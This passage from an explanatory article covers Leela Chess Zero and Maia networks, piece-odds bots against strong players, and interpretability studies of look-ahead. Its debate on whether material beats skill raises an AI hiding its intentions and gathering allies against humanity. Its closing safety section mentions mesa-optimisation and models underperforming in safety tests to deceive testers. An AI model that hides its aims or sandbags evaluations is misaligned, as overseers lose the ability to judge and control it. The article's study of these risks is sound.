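The largest network in that paper has the same dimensions and number of training steps as a file that users shared in late 2025 as BT5, so the two are probably the same network. BT5 needs about 70% more computation per position than BT4, and users disagree about whether it is better. Barbosa (2025), in *BT5-1024x15x32h-rpe-swa-2647500.pb.gz*, expected it to be stronger in correspondence chess, where players have days for a move. Another forum member, Kolby Mcgowan, replied that the developers had never finished training it, that it was weaker than BT4 even when both searched the same number of positions, and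 that only its policy was better. Barbosa cited a TCEC event and Mcgowan cited tests he did not identify, so neither made a strong case.

The developers also put BT4 itself into the self-play loop, according to an April 2026 project update that Jung (2026) reposted in *Lc0 Status Update*. Each attempt only brought the network back to its earlier strength. Training had also suffered interruptions since January, when a storage server went offline during a move between data centres with about 30% of its contents copied. The design may have learned all it can from self-play data, or the experiments may have been too short.

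### Predicting human moves

Maia, which Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues built on Lc0's code in 2020, learns to predict the moves people played instead of the moves Lc0's search would choose. It is a set of convolutional networks, each trained on games by players in one rating range. Maia plays without search, because a search would find better moves than the players Maia imitates and remove the mistakes it is meant to reproduce.

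Maia-2 (2024) covers all rating levels with one network. Allie (2025), a rival system, reads the sequence of moves in a game and predicts the next one, as a language model does with text. Maia-3, from Monroe and colleagues, uses Lc0's transformer design and adds both players' ratings to the input.

The usual measure is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the network's first choice is the move the human played. The table gives results on Allie's test set of 884,049 positions from blitz games on Lichess, a free chess site. It excludes the first ten moves of each game, which a network can memorise, and all moves after a player's clock fell below 30 seconds.

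| System | Parameters | Sees earlier moves | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (network nearest the player's rating) | 92 million | no | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | no | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | yes | 53.7% |
| Allie, without search | 355 million | yes | 55.7% |
| Allie, with search | 355 million | yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | yes | 55.4% |
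| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | yes | 57.1% |

Part of the progress comes from the extra input. The smallest Maia-3 scored 54.0% when given only the current position and 55.4% when also given the previous seven. Even without that history, it scored two percentage points higher than Maia-2, with less than a quarter of the parameters. The attention bias also helps, since the same network scored 54.7% with a simple label for each square instead.

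No system can predict human moves with 100% accuracy, because players of the same strength choose different moves in the same position. If 60% of them recapture with a pawn and 40% with a knight, the best possible prediction is right 60% of the time. The highest possible accuracy is the most popular move's share, averaged over all positions, and nobody knows its exact value. Monroe and colleagues think they are close to this limit for weak and average players, where accuracy levels off at around 50%. Strong players are more consistent, but their moves are harder to work out. Maia-3 made its largest gains on these players, up to five percentage points over earlier systems without search.

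Accuracy is also a poor measure of whether a network plays at the level of the people it imitates. A network that always picks the most popular move avoids the rarer blunders that individual players make, so it may well be stronger than any of them.

### Why ordinary best play suits a handicap badly

Piece odds are a handicap in which the stronger side starts without a given piece. A normal engine is poorly prepared for this because its search assumes strong replies, and against strong replies nearly every move loses when a knight is missing, so it has little reason to prefer a complicated position, where a human might go wrong, to a simple one. It may also exchange pieces freely, which helps the side with more material. Kaufman (2025) explains in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is.

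Lc0's developers introduced a remedy called contempt in 2023. It adjusts the network's predictions of a win, draw or loss to the strength of the two players, so a position that is lost against perfect play can count as one that the stronger player will often win. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) suggests settings for knight odds that assume a playing level of 2700 and a 250-point advantage for Lc0. Contempt does not change the policy, so the search has to examine at least 10,000 positions for contempt to work as intended.

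With contempt enabled, Lc0 played reasonably without a rook and a knight, but badly when missing only one bishop. The missing bishop leaves squares of one colour poorly protected long after the opening and leads to pawn structures unlike those in normal games. How much a position differs from the network's training games therefore depends on more than the amount of missing material.

The second remedy was to train networks for the handicap. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how the developers further trained Lc0 networks on knight-odds games between Lc0 with contempt and an engine that imitates strong human play. In February 2025, they changed the search. In the normal search, the modelled opponent plays better the more positions Lc0 examines, so the bots had to stop at about 1,000 positions at queen odds and 20,000 at knight odds. The new version keeps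 the share of each opponent reply constant after a set number of visits, so Lc0 can search more deeply while the modelled opponent still makes mistakes (Ecosyste.ms).

### Results against people

These programs play as public accounts on Lichess, where anyone can challenge them. Several strong players have also played them in matches or for prizes. In the table, 15+10 means 15 minutes for the game plus 10 seconds for each move.

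| Date | Lc0 played without | Opponent | Time | Points, Lc0 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | knight | David Navara | 5+3, later 3+2 and 3+1 | 3–7 |
| autumn 2024 | knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15+10 | 15–3 |
| by June 2025 | queen | Hikaru Nakamura | bullet | drawn |
| by June 2025 | knight | Hikaru Nakamura | blitz | 14–2 |
| June 2025 | rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| November 2025 | rook | field in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 90+30 | 22–9 |
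| March 2026 | queen, for the opponent's knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3+1 | 14–20 |

Navara faced a bot that had contempt but no special network. In the month before the match, it had scored 505 out of 551 in open blitz games without its b1 knight. But Navara had prepared by playing through more than 250 of its games, and he followed a few simple rules, such as exchanging queens and keeping the position quiet. He won so easily at first that he shortened the time limit to give the bot a chance, and both his losses came after that (Sadler, 2024, *GM David Navara*).

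Lc0 beat Lenderman in an unofficial match with 14 wins, two draws and two losses. An earlier engine, Komodo Dragon, had only three wins, eight draws and ten losses in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters. The specially trained network probably accounts for much of the difference in results between Navara's match and Lenderman's, but the opponents and time limits also changed.

Grandmaster Joel Benjamin lost to the knight-odds bot in the fifth game of a series played at a classical time limit of 60+30. A few days earlier, an international master had given the bot very slim chances, based on an older version. The loss shows that a grandmaster with an extra knight and plenty of time can lose, but one game isn't enough to estimate how often that happens.

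The Jerusalem event is better evidence for slow chess. The players competed for prize money and mostly used real boards. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that the bot won 18 of the 31 rook-odds games, drew eight and lost five. That corresponds to a rating of 2321, about the level of a FIDE master, the title below international master. With so few games, the result is consistent with any rating from about 2220 to 2460. The bot played at blitz speed and handled up to 12 games at once on one graphics card, so a stronger set-up might have scored more. Every human who won a game had a Lichess accuracy of at least 97%.

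The rook-odds bot does much better when games are faster. In blitz against grandmasters from the world's top 50, it had a performance rating of 2909, nearly 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. Strong players normally lose about 500 points of playing strength between classical chess and blitz, so the handicap seems to increase that difference only a little.

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player with a Lichess blitz rating above 2500 to win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive games against Lc0. Lc0 played without its queen, and its opponent played without a knight. The bot scored more than 86% over the first 300 games against strong players at 3+0, so Kaufman allowed one extra second per move. It took more than 400 further games before Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won the prize. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026)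 notes that he had a losing score on his first day. Wins against the bot took more than 70 moves on average, which explains why the extra second helped so much. A second challenge, with both of Lc0's knights missing, opened on 21 March at 3+0.

The open online games are far more numerous. Over a million had been played by December 2025, nearly 700,000 of them at queen odds. They represent the average opponent well, but people choose when to play, how seriously to take the game and when to stop. Kaufman, who runs the bots on his own computers and tunes them, also wrote most of these accounts. The games are public, so others can check the scores.

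### Can skill make up for missing pieces?

*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (titotal, 2023) used piece odds to examine a claim about AI. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had compared a fight between humanity and a superhuman AI to an amateur's game against a grandmaster, which the amateur cannot expect to win. titotal, an amateur who estimated his rating at about 1100, played full-strength Stockfish with various handicaps. He won nine of ten games at queen odds and about half of a few games at two-bishop odds, but needed around 50 games to win one at rook odds. He exchanged pieces whenever he could, so that the extra queen counted for more. He concluded that with enough extra resources the weaker player wins, and that humans might have such an advantage over a rogue AI if they caught it early.

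Many replies to *When do brains beat brawn in chess* on the forum LessWrong objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent because it does not try to exploit human mistakes. Commenters suggested that an engine trained against human-like opponents would do much better, and the Leela bots' results later confirmed this. In March 2025 Kaufman estimated that a human needed a Lichess blitz rating of about 2550 to break even with the queen-odds bot at 5+3, while titotal's rating was 1200.

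This refutes titotal's estimate of how much a queen is worth against a superhuman program, but the broader claim that extra material can beat superior skill still holds. Navara and Xiong won, and Kaufman expects an international master rated about 2400 to hold his own at rook odds in classical chess. The level at which material beats skill is much higher than titotal's experiment suggested.

Some of the bots' success comes from human inexperience and short time limits. Xiong said his many earlier games against the queen-odds bot had helped him. ArnieChipmunk, in *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, kept trying until the knight-odds bot entered an old, sharp opening he had studied for years, and eventually won. In a comment on Kaufman's post about the Nakamura match, Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, rated 2082 on Lichess, shared three games he had drawn against the rook-odds bot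 by locking the pawns and moving his king back and forth. But inexperience and short time limits can't explain all of the bots' success, because most of the Jerusalem players lost despite having 90 minutes and an extra rook.

Repeated preparation works because the bot changes little between games and players can lose without consequence. In a real conflict between people and an AI, either side might get only one attempt. The odds networks, by contrast, learned from many practice games against imitation humans, in a game whose rules a computer can simulate perfectly.

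Several commenters pointed to other differences that would favour the AI. Chess players see the whole board and take turns, whereas an AI outside chess could hide its intentions, find allies, act much faster than people and avoid open conflict until it was ahead. titotal had conceded some of this himself. But one commenter argued that even a much more intelligent agent gains little from planning where events are as hard to predict as next year's weather. The chess results can't show which of these effects is larger, or what a queen would be equivalent to in soldiers, money or computers.

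They do support the narrower point that testing an AI system on tasks it was never trained for can underestimate it. titotal measured what a superhuman program could do with a handicap it wasn't designed for, and the resulting estimate was far too low.

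## Experiments on look-ahead inside the networks

An Lc0 network chooses strong moves in a single pass through its layers, without the engine's search. It might use rules of thumb about the present position, such as a preference for attacking two pieces at once, or its layers might work out some of the moves that would follow. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for signs of look-ahead, by which they mean that the network uses information about future moves to choose the present one. Saying that the network searches would be a stronger claim, because search involves comparing several possible lines.

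Lc0 suited this question because its networks are public and strong. A bot that used a slightly smaller network without search reached a Lichess rating above 2600. The transformer design also helped because it has one token per square, so the researchers could look for a future move in the activations (the numbers the network computes) for the move's destination square. Their network had 15 layers and 109 million parameters. They retrained it slightly to ignore earlier positions, so they could alter a position without inventing a history for it.

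### Choosing the puzzles

Strong players choose many moves without calculating, so the researchers wanted positions where rules of thumb would probably fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a recorded best line of at least three plies. They kept a puzzle only if the Lc0 network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at least 50% and a tiny network of 390,000 parameters gave each of them at most 10%. The tiny network also had to give the opponent's reply a high probability, so that the continuation was predictable. About 22,500 puzzles passed, or one in 40.

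In the paper's main example, White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Without the rook move, the knight move just loses a piece, so a network that looks ahead should need information about h4 to choose the knight move.

### Three tests

Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information held at a particular place inside it. The researchers change the position slightly so that the winning move no longer works, and run the network on both versions. They then run it on the original again, but replace one square's activations in one layer with those from the changed version and let the later layers compute as usual. If the network now gives the winning move a lower probability, the replaced activations held information it needed.

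The change has to be subtle, because an obvious one would also affect rules of thumb. The researchers generated a few hundred changes per position, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece to another square. They picked one that made the large network no longer choose the right move but barely changed the tiny network's output. In the example, the change is on h6, between the rook's destination and the black king.

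The researchers measured how much patching lowered the log odds of the right move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. Patching the third ply's destination in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. Patching the other square with the largest effect in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first ply's destination, lowered them by an average of 0.55, which takes 50% to about 37%. In the example, h6 matters most in the early layers, h4 in the middle ones and g6 in the late ones.

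A second set of experiments traced how information gets from h4 to g6. One attention head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), affected the output far more than any other. The researchers set just one of its 64 × 64 weights to zero, the one that carries information from the third ply's destination square to the first's. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this cut the log odds by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had much less effect. A single weight out of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights could therefore matter a great deal, though in most puzzles the network depended on it less heavily.

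Of the 360 heads, the researchers identified 22 that follow knights, 27 that follow bishops and 29 that follow rooks. In the example, the rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares a rook there would attack. In 60% of puzzles with longer solutions, blocking the equivalent flow cut the log odds by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for the wrong type of piece had little effect. This suggests that the network uses these heads to calculate what the third ply would achieve.

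Neither experiment shows that the activations identify the third ply itself. For this the researchers trained a probe, a small model that tries to read one fact from a network's activations. Given the first ply's destination t, it scores every square y as a candidate for the third:

score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(t)) + c

Here h(y) and h(t) are the activations of the two squares, and training adjusts the matrices U and V and the constant c. In the example, the probe is given the knight's move to g6 and has to pick h4. On puzzles kept out of its training, it picked the right square 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a network with random weights, so the probe can't have solved the puzzles by itself.

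Probing alone can find information that a network never uses, and patching alone can show that a square matters without showing what information the network stores there. Together, the two results are fairly convincing evidence that in these puzzles the network represents the third ply and uses it to choose the first.

However, the puzzles are a narrow sample. All are tactical, and the network solves all of them. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. In the other 17%, the effects were weaker, and the single weight in L12H12 mattered less than the other 4,095 combined. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line per puzzle and did not work out the full algorithm.

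### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, repeated the tests on the same network with longer puzzles. He reports that the network considers up to seven moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, so the seventh move is the solver's fourth turn, including the present one. The evidence for the seventh move is weak because the probe's accuracy there was low, though still higher than on a random network.

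Cruz also sorted the puzzles by which plies end on the same square. L12H12 mattered most in puzzles like the knight sacrifice, where the opponent captures the piece that just moved and the solver then plays elsewhere. When all three plies ended on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. Later in a line, the fifth ply's destination likewise had a strong effect if the opponent had just captured the piece moved on the third ply, but almost none if the fifth ply was a recapture. The network seems to reuse one mechanism at several distances, but only for certain kinds of sequence.

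To test whether the network considers alternative lines, Cruz used 609 puzzles in which it split its probability about evenly between two good first moves. Patching the third ply's square in one line often made the other line's first move more likely. He takes this as evidence that the network considers both lines. It probably represents both, but the test is weaker evidence that it compares them, because the two moves share most of the probability and lowering one raises the other.

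Long patterns could also explain much of this. A network might have learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 tends to work when a rook can reach the h-file and the king is stuck in the corner. It would then need information about h4 to check that the pattern applies, so patching h4 would do the same damage. Cruz concedes that his methods can't separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching. He suggests testing positions absent from the training data, or chess with slightly altered rules, where memorised patterns should help less. The difference may also be one of degree, since a pattern that covers enough pieces and squares starts to resemble a general method.

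### Right answers that the last layers discard

Even when look-ahead finds a move, the network may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's output stage to the activations after each layer to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. In their tests, the full network played at 2268 Elo and the second-to-last layer at 1670. Yet they found 8,648 difficult puzzles that an earlier layer solved but the full network got wrong.

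The three tests gave similar results on these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe found the third ply in up to 79% of them, compared with 90% of solved puzzles. The look-ahead had apparently worked, but later computation overrode it. About 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of the puzzles the network preferred a quiet move. Yet in 97% of cases, its value output rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move it preferred.

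Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. They used the evaluation terms of an old Stockfish version to measure how the moves preferred at each layer changed king safety and threats, and found a shift toward safety near the end of the network. They then steered the network by adding a fixed set of numbers to one layer's activations to push the output in a chosen direction. When they reduced the weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

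On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The network solved 519 new puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. With steering, it also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had previously solved, so steering did more than recover answers that some layer had already found. Puzzles reward aggressive moves, and part of the gain may come from simply making the network more aggressive. But steering in random directions helped much less, which supports the paper's explanation.

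The training target does not seem to be the cause. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on the failed puzzles, the right move received 93% of the visits on average, so training would have rewarded that move if the positions had come up. A preference for safety probably helps in ordinary games but leads to mistakes in rare ones. The full engine can still find these moves, but it has to search more because the network rates them poorly.

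Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, tried to improve searchless play by further training. They had the BT4 network play itself without search for about 2,000 training steps, with a penalty to keep it from dropping moves it had originally rated as promising. Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its rating rose by about 12 ± 8 Elo. The original network had ranked the right move second in 71% of its failures, which fits the idea that it often ranks good moves just below the one it chooses.

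A comparison network trained only on puzzles scored 96.8% on them but lost about 258 Elo. Puzzle results are therefore a poor guide to playing strength, and the studies of look-ahead rely almost entirely on puzzles.

### Splitting the layers into readable features

The tests so far check for something the researchers already expected to find. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead broke BT4's computation into small parts and then asked what each part does. For each attention layer and feed-forward layer (which processes each square separately), they trained a substitute that approximates the layer's output with many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature, for example, is active on squares that the player's own knight can reach.

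In one position, White can checkmate immediately by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. BT4 gave this move only 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture with 35.8%. Lin and colleagues traced which features influenced each choice and then altered them:

| Change | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Mark h7 as defended by Black's rook | 9.3% |
| Switch off the feature that detects White's pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
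| Remove the g2 pawn from the board | 91.7% |

The g2 pawn plays no part in the checkmate. The authors suggest that it led the network to overvalue defense. This resembles the preference for safety that Sandmann and colleagues found in an older network, but one position is not enough to establish that the cause is the same.

Across many positions, the features behind the network's two top-ranked moves overlapped by only 7%. Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning. The overlap is low partly because the network scores each move from its own start and end squares, so separate features don't necessarily mean that it compares separate plans. Many features also remain hard to interpret. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, had earlier used a related method to separate features of the best line from those of inferior lines.

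### Skill settings in the Maia networks

The Maia networks predict human moves, and researchers can change the rating a network imitates without changing its weights. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) took positions where Maia-2 blunders at low ratings but plays the best move at high ones. They trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces. The probes' average accuracy was about 96% and hardly changed with the rating.

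They then retrained only the output layer, separately for each concept. In the lowest rating band, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. Most of the gain remained when they trained the layer only on activations from the highest setting, so it did not depend on fitting the layer to the low settings. The network apparently retains much of the relevant knowledge when it imitates a beginner. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) had found in *Maia-2* that the network's recognition of some concepts rose with the rating, so the result may depend on the concepts and positions tested.

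Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed each of the 128 attention heads in a version of Maia-3 at ratings from 700 to 2500. At higher ratings, the heads that mattered lay deeper in the network, by 0.88 layers on average for knight forks (attacks on two pieces at once) and a little over half a layer for forks by other pieces. These heads also shifted for quiet moves and blunders, and they shifted no more for longer checkmates than for short ones, so the shift doesn't show that stronger settings look further ahead.

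### Ladders in Leela Zero

Go has a natural test of foresight called a ladder. The attacker threatens to capture a group on every move, and the defender extends it diagonally across the board until it reaches the edge and is captured. A single defending stone in the path can save the group, so the right decision depends on what happens many moves later.

In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du (2023) studied how Leela Zero's network evaluates ladders without search. On 50 pairs of positions, the network typically gave the attacker's move a probability of about 40% when the ladder's path was clear and 3% when a stone blocked it. Patching one of the network's 256 channels (sets of numbers covering the whole board) in the first five layers accounted for 79.9% of the difference, measured in log probability. Information in this convolutional network can travel only two points per layer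 in each direction, so the network evaluates the ladder almost as soon as information about the blocking stone can reach the attacker's move.

The network could do this without playing out the ladder, since checking the diagonal for a stone would be enough in these simple positions. Leela Zero evaluates ladders about equally well in all four directions, but it has separate mechanisms for them, and Du analysed only one. A commenter on the study pointed to positions where Leela Zero fails to detect that a large group is about to be captured, and suggested that the network relies on many overlapping rules of thumb that work almost all the time.

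### What this means for AI safety

Jenner and colleagues connect their work to the possibility of learned optimisation (also called mesa-optimisation), in which training produces a network that itself searches for actions that score well on some objective, perhaps not the one its developers intended. They suggest studying this risk on a small scale in chess networks. Their results show that a network can learn to use future moves without being designed to. They did not look for an internal objective, and a network can look ahead in chess without representing an objective that it could apply to other tasks.

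The later studies raise a more immediate concern, that a model's answers can understate its abilities. Sandmann and colleagues warn that finding an algorithm inside a network is not enough to predict its behaviour. Jiao and colleagues draw a parallel with language models that perform below their ability in safety tests. Maia-2 shows that such a gap can exist, but its developers intended it to imitate weak players, so it is not evidence of whether a model would create a gap to deceive its testers.

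These results leave open whether language models look ahead in the same way. Jenner and colleagues note that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. The rules are fixed, the whole position is visible, and the policy learned to match the results of a tree search, so training directly rewarded approximating that search. Language models learn largely from text, and they can also plan by writing out intermediate steps. The methods are also harder to apply to language models, because in chess an engine supplies the correct line and the researchers know which square to examine, whereas an open-ended conversation may have no single correct continuation.
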